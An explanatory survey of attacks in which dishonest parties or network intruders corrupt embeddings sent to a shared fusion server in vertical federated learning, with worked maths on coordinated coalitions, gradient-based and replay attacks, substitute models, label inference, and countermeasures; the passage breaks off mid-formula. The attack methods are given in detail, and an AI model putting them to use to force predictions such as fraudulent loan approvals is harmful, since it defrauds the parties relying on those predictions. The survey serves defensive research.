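# Coordinated attacks on shared predictions through corrupted embeddings

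## How several parties make one prediction from their embeddings

In collaborative inference, several parties make one prediction from data they hold separately. Each party has different information about the same case, such as a bank customer or a minute of somebody's day. It keeps the raw data, turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and sends the embedding to a central machine called the fusion server. The server joins the embeddings, and a trained model maps the result to a label, such as "lend" or "refuse" for the customer, or "sitting" or "not sitting" for the minute.

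This works only if the parties send the correct embeddings. An adversary who controls some of them can coordinate the false embeddings they send so that the server returns the label the adversary wants. Research on this problem is fairly recent. In *RVFR* (2021), Liu, Xie and colleagues presented what was to their knowledge the first defence with guarantees against attacks at prediction time.

### From raw data to a label

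A model can predict whether someone is sitting down from the readings of their phone and smartwatch. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) treats ten sources of readings as ten parties: the phone's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, the watch's accelerometer and compass, location, audio, the state of the phone (battery, wifi, ringer), environmental sensors such as the light meter, and the time of day. The main illustration in *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) is the same kind of system with two parties, a bank and a finance company that hold different records on the same people. To score loans, they use a joint model that rates each person's credit as high or low.

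Write M for the number of parties, so that M is 10 for the sensors and 2 for the loan. Party i starts from its raw data x_i and runs its own local model g_i on it. The output is its embedding:

h_i = g_i(x_i)

For the watch, x_i might be the 500 or so acceleration readings from a 20-second window, and h_i a few dozen numbers that summarise how strongly and how regularly the wrist moved. An embedding is usually shorter than the data behind it, so it is easier to send from small devices with little bandwidth. Sending embeddings also lets the bank contribute to the prediction without handing over its customers' accounts.

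The server lays the embeddings end to end in a fixed order:

h = (h_1, h_2, …, h_M)

Each h_i is now one block of the combined vector h. The order matters, because the next step relies on finding the watch's numbers in the watch's place. That step is the fusion model f, which the server applies to the whole vector to get the predicted label:

ŷ = f(h)

In practice f usually produces a probability for each possible label, and the prediction is the label with the highest probability. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the server sends these probabilities back to every party. A party may also query the same case several times, up to a fixed limit, because messages sometimes get lost. Both features help honest parties, but dishonest parties can also use them.

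The function f takes one long vector as its input. The pipeline does not limit the influence of any one block of that vector, and Pang and colleagues found inputs for one party that determine the joint prediction almost regardless of what the other parties contribute.

### The two datasets behind most of the examples

The sitting example comes from the ExtraSensory dataset, which Vaizman, Ellis and Lanckriet (2016) describe in *Recognizing Detailed Human Context In-the-Wild from Smartphones and Smartwatches*. They recruited sixty people in San Diego, almost all students or research assistants, who ran an app on their own phones for about a week. Fifty-six also wore a watch. Every minute the app recorded about 20 seconds of readings, and the participants reported what they were doing from a menu of more than 100 labels. This produced 308,320 labelled minutes.

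Combining the sensors improved accuracy slightly. The researchers scored each classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on minutes when a label applies and on minutes when it doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Across 25 labels, the best single sensor averaged 0.75, and a classifier that joined the features of six sensors into one vector averaged 0.77.

In *CoPur*, Liu and colleagues built their ten-party version from one user's data, with "sitting" or "not sitting" as the label. They trained on the first 1,721 samples and tested on the remaining 465. At one sample a minute, that is about 36 hours of data, and it tests a defence on only one person's habits.

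The other dataset, *NUS-WIDE*, comes from the National University of Singapore and contains 269,648 Flickr images with user tags and correct labels for 81 concepts. Liu and colleagues describe each image by 634 visual features and 1,000 text features, and classify it as buildings, grass, animal, water or person. They divide the features among four parties. One holds 360 visual features, another holds the remaining 274, and the other two hold 500 text features each. They train on 60,000 samples. They test targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen label, on 1,000 samples, and untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, on 10,000.

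For convenience, the experiment splits the visual features of a photograph between two of the four parties, giving 360 to one and 274 to the other. No real organisations divide data this way. Because both hold features of the same picture, the parties probably have more overlap than a bank and a finance company would.

### How the parties train their models together

The loan arrangement is an example of vertical federated learning, in which parties that hold different features of the same cases jointly train a model and predict with it, without sharing raw data. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank with credit histories and a retailer with shopping histories for the same customers. In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold the same features for different cases. For example, thousands of phone owners, each with their own typing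 data, can train one keyboard model.

Vertical training starts with matching the two firms' records for each customer. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists two ways to do this. The parties can join their records on a shared identifier, or they can encrypt them and leave the matching to a trusted third party. One party also has to supply the correct labels for past cases. Suppose the bank does this, since it knows who repaid, and also runs the fusion server. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) describes this two-party arrangement, in which the party with the labels also holds the fusion model.

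Training uses a loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. The gradient lists, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly.

A round of training then runs as *UIFV* (2024) sets out. Both firms compute embeddings for a batch of past customers. The server joins the blocks, predicts, compares the predictions with the true outcomes and computes the loss and its gradients. It updates the fusion model, then sends each party the gradient for that party's own block, and the party uses it to adjust its local model. Over many rounds the system drives down the average loss on the n past cases,

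L = (1/n) Σ_j ℓ(ŷ_j, y_j)

where y_j is the true label of case j and ℓ the loss on a single case. Liu and colleagues, in *RVFR*, add a term that penalises needlessly complicated local models.

*From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) explains that the server aggregates models in horizontal federated learning, but collects features or calculates the loss in vertical federated learning. In the horizontal case, every participant gets a full copy of the model and predicts alone, so a dishonest participant can't affect anyone else's predictions during prediction, as Pang and colleagues point out. In the vertical case, no participant can make the joint prediction alone. Every loan decision needs a new embedding from the finance company, and each new embedding is another opportunity for an attack.

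### Why a median doesn't work here

Horizontal federated learning has a well-studied remedy for dishonest participants. All participants train the same model, so each sends a gradient showing which way to move the same set of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses a server that receives these gradients from many machines, some of which may send anything, and takes the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the server collects the corresponding entry from every machine and keeps the middle value. If five machines send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5,000 for the same parameter, the median is 1.1, and the absurd value does almost no harm. As long as most machines are honest, the median can't fall outside the range of honest values.

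Robust averaging doesn't suit the ten sensors, because the same entry can mean different things in different blocks. The first entry of the watch's block might describe the strength of the wrist's movements, and the first entry of the audio block the loudness of the room, so their average would be meaningless. The blocks can also differ in length. Vaizman and colleagues, for example, used 17 features for location and 46 for the watch's accelerometer. Robust averaging is even less suited to the bank and the finance company, because two parties have no majority. By Pang and colleagues' count, most real vertical systems have two participants and none has more than four. In *CoPur*, Liu and colleagues therefore set aside all robust averaging methods as not applicable.

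Each party could instead send the server its own guess at the label rather than an embedding. The guesses would be comparable, so it would make sense to combine them with a median or a vote. Vaizman and colleagues tried something similar when they trained a separate classifier for each of six sensors and averaged the six probabilities. On their data, this scored 0.80, slightly better than the 0.77 for the joined vector.

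But their study also shows that a majority vote can be wrong even when every sensor is accurate. Some participants ran on a treadmill with the phone lying still beside them. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope correctly recorded no movement, and presumably so did its location service, while the watch recorded a person running. A majority vote would have classified the owner as at rest, and a server that discards whichever block disagrees with the others would have discarded the watch's. Yet when the researchers added the watch's features to a classifier that had used only the phone's motion sensors, it confused such activities less often.

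The server can still use some correlations between the blocks. A moving wrist usually goes with a moving phone, and a borrower who misses payments at one firm has often missed them at another. But the server has to learn these correlations from honest data, and they hold only most of the time.

### Why the server can't check an embedding

To verify that h_i equals g_i(x_i), the server would have to run the local model on the raw data, but the parties set up the system to avoid sending raw data. For example, the ExtraSensory app protected its users' privacy by computing standard audio features on the phone and sending only those, so no recordings of conversations reached the laboratory. Whoever runs the server receives plausible audio features and can't tell whether they came from a microphone or a malicious program.

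What the server can check is form. It can count the entries and see whether they lie in the usual range. Yao and colleagues allow for a simple detector of this kind, and restrict their attacker to changes small enough to stay within its limit. Liu and colleagues, in *CoPur*, let the attacker send values of any size, which makes for a stronger adversary on paper and a more conspicuous one in practice. (The time of day, oddly included among the ten sensors, is an exception to all this. The server has a clock.)

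Even access to the raw data wouldn't prove that an embedding is genuine, because a finance company willing to invent an embedding can also invent the customer's records and run its local model on them correctly.

### Who corrupts the embeddings, and when

Corruption during training changes the models. For example, a malicious party can teach the fusion model to produce the attacker's label whenever a hidden trigger pattern appears later. Corruption at prediction time leaves the models unchanged, and the adversary only chooses the blocks that its parties send for the case being predicted.

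How much each of these matters depends on who owns the parties. In the sensor system of Liu and colleagues, the server's operator owns all ten sensors. It can guard them well while it trains the models, and the danger comes after the devices are deployed. The finance company is a separate business that the bank doesn't control. If it is malicious, Liu and colleagues expect it to attack both during training and at prediction time.

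The adversary may be a party itself or someone between a party and the server. A dishonest finance company can alter its raw data or local model, or make up an embedding. Its motive may be the loan decision or the fees. Pang and colleagues note that participants often earn a fee for each prediction according to how much their data contributed to it, so a party whose block outweighs the others collects most of the money.

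Yao and colleagues study an outside adversary that reads, replays and alters messages on the channels between the parties and the server, for example to get a loan approved for a customer who doesn't qualify. The adversary doesn't know the fusion model or the embeddings on the channels it leaves alone, and limited computing power and bandwidth keep it from corrupting more than a set number of channels.

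These two cases look the same to the server, since in both a false block arrives under a legitimate party's name. If the parties sign their messages cryptographically, the server will detect when an outsider has changed one, but signatures don't help when a finance company itself sends a false block.

An attacker can also make a party send nothing. The server can detect the gap, but a gap is weak evidence of an attack because honest sensors often drop out too. In ExtraSensory, users switch off the microphone or take off the watch, and only 176,941 of the 308,320 labelled minutes (about 57%) have readings from all six main sensors. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider attackers who silence some parties and falsify the blocks of others.

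Pang's adversary controls a single participant, while Liu's and Yao's can control several. A group of parties compromised by one adversary is called a coalition. It is more dangerous than the same number of parties misbehaving separately, because the adversary can choose all of their embedding blocks together to target a single label.

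## The joint attack as an optimisation problem

An attack at prediction time resembles training, except that the coalition adjusts its embeddings instead of the models, until the prediction fits a label of its choice instead of the true label.

### The objective

Split the combined vector h into the coalition's blocks, h_adv, and the honest parties' blocks, h_benign, and write y^A for the label the adversary wants. In *RVFR*, Liu and colleagues state the attack as

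min over h_adv of ℓ( f({h_adv, h_benign}), y^A )

and they keep the same objective in *CoPur* a year later. The coalition can change h_adv and nothing else.

Yao and colleagues suggest cross-entropy, among other options, for the loss ℓ. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the server assigns to the target label. If the server assigns "lend" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 90% about 0.1. With two labels, the attack succeeds once the loss drops below 0.69, and any further drop adds a safety margin. For an untargeted attack, they reverse the sign, so that the coalition drives up the loss on the label it wants to avoid. With only two labels, the targeted and untargeted versions are the same problem.

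The objective is subject to a limit of αM parties in the coalition, where α is the fraction of parties the adversary can control. With ten sensors and α = 0.3, the coalition can include at most three sensors. In *RVFR*'s experiments, each party's embedding has 32 numbers, so a server with four parties receives 128, and an adversary with one party chooses 32 of them.

*RVFR* assumes an adversary who knows every party's features and the labels. This assumption is generous to the attacker. Liu and colleagues concede in *CoPur* that a real attacker may struggle to get the fusion model and the honest embeddings. Attackers without them have to estimate what they need, for example from the server's answers. But full knowledge is a useful starting point because it separates what a coalition gains by coordinating from what it gains by being well informed.

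*When Attackers Meet AI* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) had earlier studied a similar problem in radio. In it, n devices measure the signal energy on a television channel and report it to a fusion centre, which decides whether the channel is free. One attacker controls m of the devices and chooses their reports jointly to try to force a wrong decision. The attacker always succeeds if m equals n, but only some of the time if m is smaller. The devices all report the same kind of quantity, though, so the fusion centre can compare their reports with one another.

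### Gradient descent on the corrupted blocks

Liu and colleagues solve the problem with projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image classifiers. It uses the same kind of gradient that the server sends each party during training. The attacker computes it against the target label instead of the true one, and applies it directly to the block:

h_adv ← h_adv − η · ∂ℓ/∂h_adv

Here η is the step size. The coalition repeats the update, recomputing the gradient each time. The gradient covers all of the coalition's blocks at once, so each party's next step depends on what its partners are currently sending.

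Suppose the server converts a score s for "lend" into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The bank's honest block contributes −2 to the score, and the finance company's block is a single number that the server adds to it. The honest value of that number is 0, which gives the customer a 12% probability of "lend". With η = 1, the first step raises the company's number to 0.88 and the probability to 25%. The second step raises them to 1.63 and 41%, and the third to 2.22 and 56%, at which point the customer gets the loan.

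"Projected" means that after each step, the attacker moves any number outside its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the finance company can't send more than 1. The second step takes its number to 1.63, the projection returns it to 1, and the probability stays at 27% however many more steps the company takes.

In *CoPur*, Liu and colleagues leave the projection out. Their attack tries to make the server predict "grass" on the NUS-WIDE photographs and the opposite of the true label on the sensor data. After a few dozen steps, corrupting one of the four parties lowers an undefended server's accuracy on the photographs to 4.5%. Corrupting one of the ten sensors does less damage, leaving the server right on 40.4% of the minutes, with a reported spread of 17 points either way. The corrupted sensor is the tenth, which going by the order of the paper's list is the time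 of day, and the server could have checked that.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best attack. It follows the slope from wherever it starts and can stop at a point where no small step helps, even though a much better combination exists elsewhere. If an attack found this way fails, the server may be robust, or the search may have got stuck.

### Why the size of the change is often unlimited

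Attacks on images usually allow only small changes, because a person might look at the picture. For example, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, allow each pixel to change by at most 2/255 of its range and allow one changed word in the accompanying text. Liu and colleagues set no limit on changes to an embedding, because nobody looks at it and the server has no original to compare it with.

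An unlimited attacker is also convenient for proofs, because a guarantee against blocks of any size covers every limited attack as well. A guarantee that holds only for changes up to some small size does not cover a block whose numbers are a thousand times larger than usual.

The argument is weaker for experiments. A search without limits may settle on enormous values, since they lower the loss fastest. A defence that catches those values can survive the search and still miss a subtle change, which is harder to detect.

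### Coalitions that send nothing

A corrupted party can also withhold its block. Write Ω for the set of parties that do report and h_Ω for their blocks. The missing-feature attack in *CoPur* is

min over the choice of silent parties of ℓ( f(h_Ω), y^A ), with at most αM silent parties

This attack has no vector to adjust, so gradient descent doesn't apply. The attacker only chooses which sensors go silent. With ten sensors and one to three silent ones, there are 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 possibilities, and an attacker who knows the model could try them all. Liu and colleagues report that this attack isn't very effective on its own, which makes sense because silence can only remove evidence, and the prediction then uses only honest blocks.

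In the combined attack, the adversary picks the silent parties and the other parties' false blocks together, and both groups share the same cap:

min over the silent parties and h_adv of ℓ( f({h_adv, h_benign}), y^A ), with silent plus lying parties ≤ αM

If the server fills a missing block with zeros, a party that can send anything has no obvious reason to stay silent, because it could send the zeros itself. Silence helps an adversary who can jam a sensor but can't forge its messages. It may also help when the silent party's honest block would have contradicted a partner's corrupted one. *CoPur* tests silence combined with corruption. When the audio party sends nothing and the tenth sensor sends a corrupted block, the undefended server's accuracy is 38.3%, compared with 40.4% when the audio party participates normally. The difference is far too small to be meaningful, given the spread in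 both figures.

### Limits on each block

An attacker may accept a limit in order to avoid detection. The general form gives each corrupted party i its own allowance ε_i and requires

‖h̃_i − h_i‖ ≤ ε_i

where h̃_i is the false block, h_i the honest one, and ‖·‖ some measure of the distance between them. The objective is unchanged, and the projection step comes back to enforce the limit.

Yao and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single number and cap that change at β(ub − lb), where ub and lb are the largest and smallest numbers in the coalition's honest embeddings, and β lies between 0 and 1. If those numbers run from −1 to 3 and β is 0.3, the attacker can move each one by up to 1.2. They take the range over all the corrupted blocks together, so the limit is the same for a party whose numbers are normally tiny as for a partner whose numbers are large. A detector that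 checks each block against that party's usual range would flag such a large change to tiny numbers, which is a reason to set the limits block by block.

In tests on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with the data divided among seven parties, the attack success rate rises with β up to about 0.3 and then barely changes. So an unlimited attacker may gain less from the extra freedom than expected, at least on this dataset and with this search method.

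*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a single dishonest party in a two-party system. The paper's formulation limits the distance between the party's false and honest embeddings because existing detectors look for statistical differences between them. Its algorithm replaces this hard limit with a penalty added to the loss, so the attacker trades some effect for stealth, and an individual embedding can still exceed the intended distance. Even with the penalty, accuracy falls by an average of 34 percentage points across four datasets when the party tampers with every case.

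The blocks can use different measures of distance. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on models that take an image and a text. The attack limits the change to each pixel of the image and the overall length of the change to the text's embedding. A coalition of a camera and a microphone would face a similar mix of limits.

### When the fusion model only adds

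Limits also make it possible to ask how much a coalition gains from coordinating. The simplest case is a linear fusion model with two labels. The server computes a score

s = b + w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_M·h_M

and predicts the target label if s is above 0. Here b is a constant, w_i is a list of fixed weights, one for each number in block i, and w_i·h_i means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A higher score always means a lower loss on the target label, so the coalition wants to make s as large as possible.

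Let A be the set of corrupted parties. When they replace their honest blocks with false ones, the honest parties' terms cancel and the score changes by

s̃ − s = Σ_{i in A} w_i·(h̃_i − h_i)

Each term contains only one party's block. If each party has its own limit, the coalition gets the largest sum when each party makes its own term as large as possible, which it can do alone. Suppose no number in party i's block may move by more than ε_i. The party then moves each number by ε_i, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if its weight is negative. This adds ε_i‖w_i‖₁ to the score, where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The coalition's total effect is the sum of these amounts.

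For example, if the honest score is −1 and each corrupted sensor can add at most 0.4, two sensors can raise the score to −0.2 and three can raise it to 0.2. The third sensor is decisive, but it sends the same block whether or not the other two are corrupted. In this model, the attack's success depends on how many sensors are corrupted, and those sensors only have to agree on the target label.

If the attack can change embeddings without limit, any party with a nonzero weight can raise the score by any amount, so one corrupted sensor is enough.

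The same reasoning holds even if each party's contribution is a complicated function of its own block, as long as the server only adds the contributions. For example, Vaizman and colleagues average the probabilities from six sensors. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so a corrupted sensor can move the average by at most one sixth, however large the numbers it sends.

Some models of sensor attacks exclude coordination. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) considers devices that report a radio channel as busy or free, and assumes that each dishonest ("Byzantine") device falsifies its report independently. If 30% of the devices are dishonest and each turns "busy" into "free" half the time, then 15% of "busy" reports arrive as "free". Assuming independence makes the analysis much easier, but the model can't show what a coordinated group could do.

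With three or more labels, coordination can help even when every score is linear, because the target has to beat several rivals at once. Suppose label A leads the target by 2 points and label B leads it by 0.5. Two corrupted parties can each cut these leads by a total of 1.5 points, split in any way. A party acting alone should use all 1.5 points against A, which leaves both rivals 0.5 ahead. If both parties do this, the target overtakes A by 1 point but still loses to B. If they coordinate, they can use 2.2 points against A and 0.8 against B, and the target wins. The parties' effects still add up exactly, but the parties need to agree on how to divide their points between A and B.

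### When the fusion model multiplies

The gain from coordination can be much larger when the effect of one block depends on the contents of another. Take two parties that send one number each, and a server that multiplies them:

s = h_1 × h_2

The server gives the target label if the score is above 1. The honest values are 0.1 and −0.1, and each party can send anything from −2 to 2.

| Who sends a false value | h_1 | h_2 | Score |
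|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Party 1 | −2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Party 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both, each making its separate best choice | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Both, coordinated | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Party 1 sees a negative number from party 2, so its best response is a large negative number. Party 2 sees a positive number and responds with a large positive one. Either choice would help on its own, but together they push the score to −4, much further from the target than with no attack. If the parties coordinate, they only need to choose the same sign, so −2 and −2 would work as well as 2 and 2.

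We can see where the difference comes from by writing d_1 and d_2 for the changes the parties make:

s̃ = h_1h_2 + h_2d_1 + h_1d_2 + d_1d_2

The two middle terms are the parties' separate effects, and the last is the interaction between them. When each party makes its separate best choice, the separate effects are 0.21 each and the interaction is −4.41. In the coordinated attack with 2 and 2, the separate effects are −0.19 and 0.21, and the interaction is 3.99. Party 1's change would lower the score if it acted alone, but the interaction raises the score by more than that loss.

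Joint gradient descent may not find this solution. The slope for party 1 is h_2 and the slope for party 2 is h_1, so from 0.1 and −0.1 the two values move towards each other in equal steps and stop at zero, where the score is 0. Any imbalance prevents this. If party 2 starts at −0.09 instead, both values end up positive and climb to 2. Taking turns also works. Party 1 moves to −2, and party 2, knowing this, also sends −2. For this pair, coordination requires only that one party knows what the other has decided to send.

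The coordinated pair also needs less information about the honest data. Party 1 acting alone has to know the sign of party 2's honest value, or it may push the score in the wrong direction. Two corrupted parties that each send 2 produce a score of 4 whatever the honest values were.

### Evidence from images and text

Neural networks generally contain interactions between their inputs, though real fusion models do more than multiply two numbers. The closest measured parallel comes from research on models that combine an image with a text. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) divides attacks on both inputs into those that change each input independently and those in which one change influences the other. Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds on a task where the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

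A strong attack on the image alone succeeds 77.3% of the time against a model called ALBEF. Changing the image and the text independently lowers the success rate to 70.6%, while coordinating the changes raises it to 79.3%. The corresponding rates for a second model, TCL, are 72.5%, 66.5% and 76.4%. The coordinated attack resembles taking turns in the product example, because the attacker changes the text first and then searches for an image that works with the changed text.

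In these results, coordination helps mostly by keeping the two changes from interfering with each other. It adds only two to four percentage points over the best attack on the image alone. Independent changes don't always interfere, though. When Zhang and colleagues target ALBEF's internal embeddings instead of its label scores, changing both inputs independently succeeds 52.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the image alone and 33.2% for the text alone. On a task of matching pictures with captions, the coordinated attack is sometimes slightly worse than the independent one.

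The comparison is still imperfect, since one attacker holds both inputs and no honest party contributes anything. Experiments on collaborative inference are less informative about coordination. Yao and colleagues find that attack success rises as they corrupt more parties, but they always choose the corrupted blocks together, so their results don't separate the effect of coordination from that of the number of corrupted parties. In the main experiments in *CoPur*, the targeted attack has one lying party. When several parties lie, each reverses the sign of its own embedding and enlarges it, without regard to the others. Measuring the value of coordination would require attacking with the same coalition twice, once with blocks chosen separately and once with blocks chosen jointly.

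### When coordination adds power

The size of the permitted change largely determines whether coordination helps. For very small changes, a smooth fusion model is close to linear around the honest embeddings. Halving every change halves each party's separate effect but cuts the interaction between two parties to a quarter, so the interaction becomes negligible when the limits are tight enough.

The product example has an exact threshold if the range from −2 to 2 is replaced with a rule that neither party can move its number by more than ε. When ε is below 0.1, the parties' separate best choices are also their best joint choice, so coordination adds nothing. Above 0.1, a coordinated pair does better, and it can force the target label once ε exceeds about 1. A single party can force that label only with a change of more than 10. Two parties that each make their separate best choice also fail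 to force it when ε is between about 1 and 10.

If the limit is very loose or absent, a single party may be able to force the label without help, as Pang and colleagues found. A bank worried about one finance company therefore has little reason to worry about coordination. Coordination is a greater concern for a server with ten sensors if no sensor can decide the label alone and the fusion model responds to combinations of their readings, such as a still phone and a moving wrist.

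## What the attackers know and how they make up for what they do not

The gradient-descent attack in *CoPur* relies on full knowledge of the fusion model and the honest parties' embeddings. An employee of the bank might be able to copy its model, and an intruder on the network might read the other parties' messages. A finance company that only supplies data would normally see neither the model nor the messages.

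Most published attacks therefore assume an attacker who knows less. The attacker makes up for the missing knowledge with the server's responses, a few known labels, outside data, or the gradients it received during training. Researchers have nearly always tested these attacks with one dishonest party, usually in a two-party system.

### Attacks that use the server's answers

In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a party that supplies features and sees the probabilities the server returns. They argue that this access is realistic because participants may need the probabilities to make their own decisions and to work out what each party's data is worth.

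The simpler of the two attacks is the replay attack. The finance company stores the embeddings it sent for customers to whom the server assigned "lend" with high confidence. When it wants a loan for someone who doesn't qualify, it sends one of these instead of that person's own embedding. The stored embedding is genuine, so checking the range of its values would not reveal the attack. But the server's high confidence in the original prediction came partly from the bank's data, so the stored embedding may not be enough to produce "lend" when the bank's data weighs against the new applicant.

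In the generation attack, the attacker searches for an embedding that is more likely to produce the prediction it wants. It makes small changes to its block and estimates the gradient from how the probabilities change. A customer can often apply for only one loan in a given period, so the attacker may be unable to experiment on the case that matters. It therefore finds in advance a single embedding that turns "refuse" into "lend" for a set of customers the server would confidently refuse. With more than two labels, it prepares a separate embedding for each pair of original and target labels.

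An attacker can behave honestly during training and attack only afterwards. In that case, the generation attack succeeds nearly 99% of the time on three two-label tasks (company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews) once the attacker holds more than 30% of the features. To do well on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), it needs more than half of each picture. The replay attack generally needs more than half of the features.

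Qiu and colleagues also report a success rate of nearly 90% on a two-label task for an attacker with only 10% of the features. The attacker must tamper with the embeddings of 1% of the target label's training cases to make the fusion model more sensitive to the attacker's block. An outsider who takes over a party after training can't do this.

Success also depends heavily on the original label and the label the attacker wants instead. With 30% of each CIFAR-10 picture, the generation attack turns "horse" into "deer" 87% of the time, but "horse" into "automobile" only 0.01% of the time. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has an easier job, because an embedding built to turn dogs into cats will sometimes turn them into deer instead.

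Qiu and colleagues tried two countermeasures. One is to normalise each block, rescaling its numbers to a standard size before the fusion model uses them. This cuts the attack's success rate on the bankruptcy data from over 99% to 30% when the attacker has 10% of the features, and on the digits from 85% to 0% when the attacker has 30%. It does little once the attacker has more than half of the features. Normalising works largely by spoiling the small experiments that the attacker uses to estimate its gradient, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could switch to a search that doesn't need them.

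The other countermeasure is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the fusion model. It hardly affects the attacks on the bankruptcy and click data. On the image data, it stops the generation attack only by making the server's own predictions much worse.

### Inputs that dominate the other parties

A prepared embedding has to work with whatever data the honest parties send for the case. Pang and colleagues make this the attacker's main goal. They define an adversarial dominating input as an input x* from the attacker for which

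Var( f(x*, X_B) ) ≤ ε

where X_B is the other parties' data, which varies from case to case, f is the server's score for the target label, and ε is a small number. In other words, the attacker keeps its own input fixed while the bank's records change from one customer to the next, and the score hardly moves.

Suppose the finance company sends an ordinary input, and the probabilities of "lend" for four different bank records are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, with a variance of about 0.11. With a dominating input, the probabilities might be 0.97, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.94, with a variance of 0.00025. The variance would be just as low if all four probabilities were close to zero, so the attacker also has to push the score towards the target label.

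This is more demanding than fooling the server on many cases. Pang and colleagues tested a standard method that finds one fixed change to fool an image classifier on as many pictures as possible. The change fooled a joint model about 90% of the time on handwritten digits. But when one party applied it to its own part of each picture, none of the resulting inputs reached 95% on the researchers' measure of domination, while more than a third of the inputs they had designed to dominate did.

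The attack assumes that one dishonest party can query the system and has a small sample of data for the other parties to use as their inputs while it searches. In the example, the bank would have to run its half of the prediction on records that the finance company supplied. Liu and Jiang, in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, object that so many queries use a lot of resources and are likely to alert the server's operator, and that other parties' data is difficult to get.

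### Attacks on a substitute model

A server can make these attacks harder by not returning probabilities. The attacker can still train an imitation of the fusion model, called a substitute or surrogate model, and design an embedding that fools it. The attacker hopes the same embedding will also fool the server's model.

Qiu and colleagues try this with an attacker who knows the labels of 1% of the training cases. The attacker's substitute takes only the attacker's own embeddings as input, so it can't predict how the honest blocks will affect the result. The attacker therefore makes its block look as typical of the target label as possible. Combined with the same tampering during training, this still works well when the attacker has more than half of the features, or more than 30% of them on two-label tasks.

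PGAC, the attack that Liu and Jiang presented in 2025, doesn't need labels from the training data at all. The attacker has its own unlabelled part of the training images, the gradients it received during training, and a set of labelled images from elsewhere. The outside images must include the target label, but they can come from a different source and include many other labels. PGAC then works in three steps:

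1. The attacker trains a substitute on the outside images. It adjusts the embeddings so that a second model can't tell outside images from training images, which makes what the substitute learns more likely to carry over. Labels that seem to be missing from the training data get less weight.
2. It pushes the substitute to give the same gradients for the attacker's training cases as the real server did.
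3. It uses outside images in place of the other party's data, with the most informative regions emphasised. It then looks for a change to its own input that produces the target label and leaves the stand-in images with as little influence as possible.

Liu and Jiang test PGAC on three image collections, with two parties that each hold half of every image. On photographs of office objects, the substitute agrees with the real server 92% of the time and the attack succeeds 95.6% of the time. With the real training labels and the other party's real data, the attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time, so lacking that knowledge lowers the success rate by only about four percentage points. Liu and Jiang also adapt the attacks of Pang's and Qiu's teams to use the same outside images. Both succeed less than 66% of the time, though they weren't designed for these conditions.

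The outside data in these tests is quite close to the training data. The office photographs, for example, come from an online shop, a webcam and a better camera, and all three show the same 31 kinds of object. The finance company would need similarly close data, such as another lender's loan records with the outcomes included.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues extended the method to networks in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (2026). In a citation network, for instance, each case is a paper, and the parties hold different facts about the papers and different links between them. The extended attack, SGAC, succeeds 81% to 86% of the time on three networks. With real labels and the other party's real data, it succeeds 92% to 98% of the time, so lacking this information reduces the success rate more here than it does with images.

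Both papers assume one attacker, and both add honest parties to test whether they dilute the attacker's influence. With 32 honest parties besides the party that holds the labels, PGAC still succeeds 85% of the time and SGAC 75%, although the attacker has only about 1.5% of the features. This is surprising because Qiu's attacker, which did not tamper with training, needed a far larger share to do well on images. I would want another group to repeat the result before relying on it.

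Both attacks use the gradients from training, so the obvious countermeasure is to make those gradients less informative. Adding a little random noise has almost no effect on either attack, but adding enough defeats both. Keeping only a small fraction of the noisy gradient's entries also defeats both. PGAC fails when the server keeps 25% of the entries or fewer, but the system's accuracy falls from about 92% to 61%. SGAC fails at 30% or fewer, and accuracy falls to 60%.

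Liu, Jiang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the server includes examples of attacks in its training data. This lowered SGAC's success rate by up to 24 points when the server had trained on the same version of the attack. A version it hadn't seen still succeeded more than 81% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by about 19 points.

### Working out the labels during training

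Attackers who need labels can often get them from the training process. In label inference, a party that supplies only features tries to work out the private labels of the training cases. This is itself a breach of privacy, since the bank may want to keep confidential who repaid their loans. A dishonest party can also use label inference to learn which embeddings belong to the target label.

One source of information is the gradient. The server's error on a case is its list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose it gives "lend" 70% and "refuse" 30%. If "lend" is correct, the error is (−0.3, 0.3), and if "refuse" is correct, it is (0.7, −0.7). The server uses this error to calculate the gradient it sends back. If the fusion model has a single layer and there are two labels, the finance company receives

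gradient = e · (w_lend − w_refuse)

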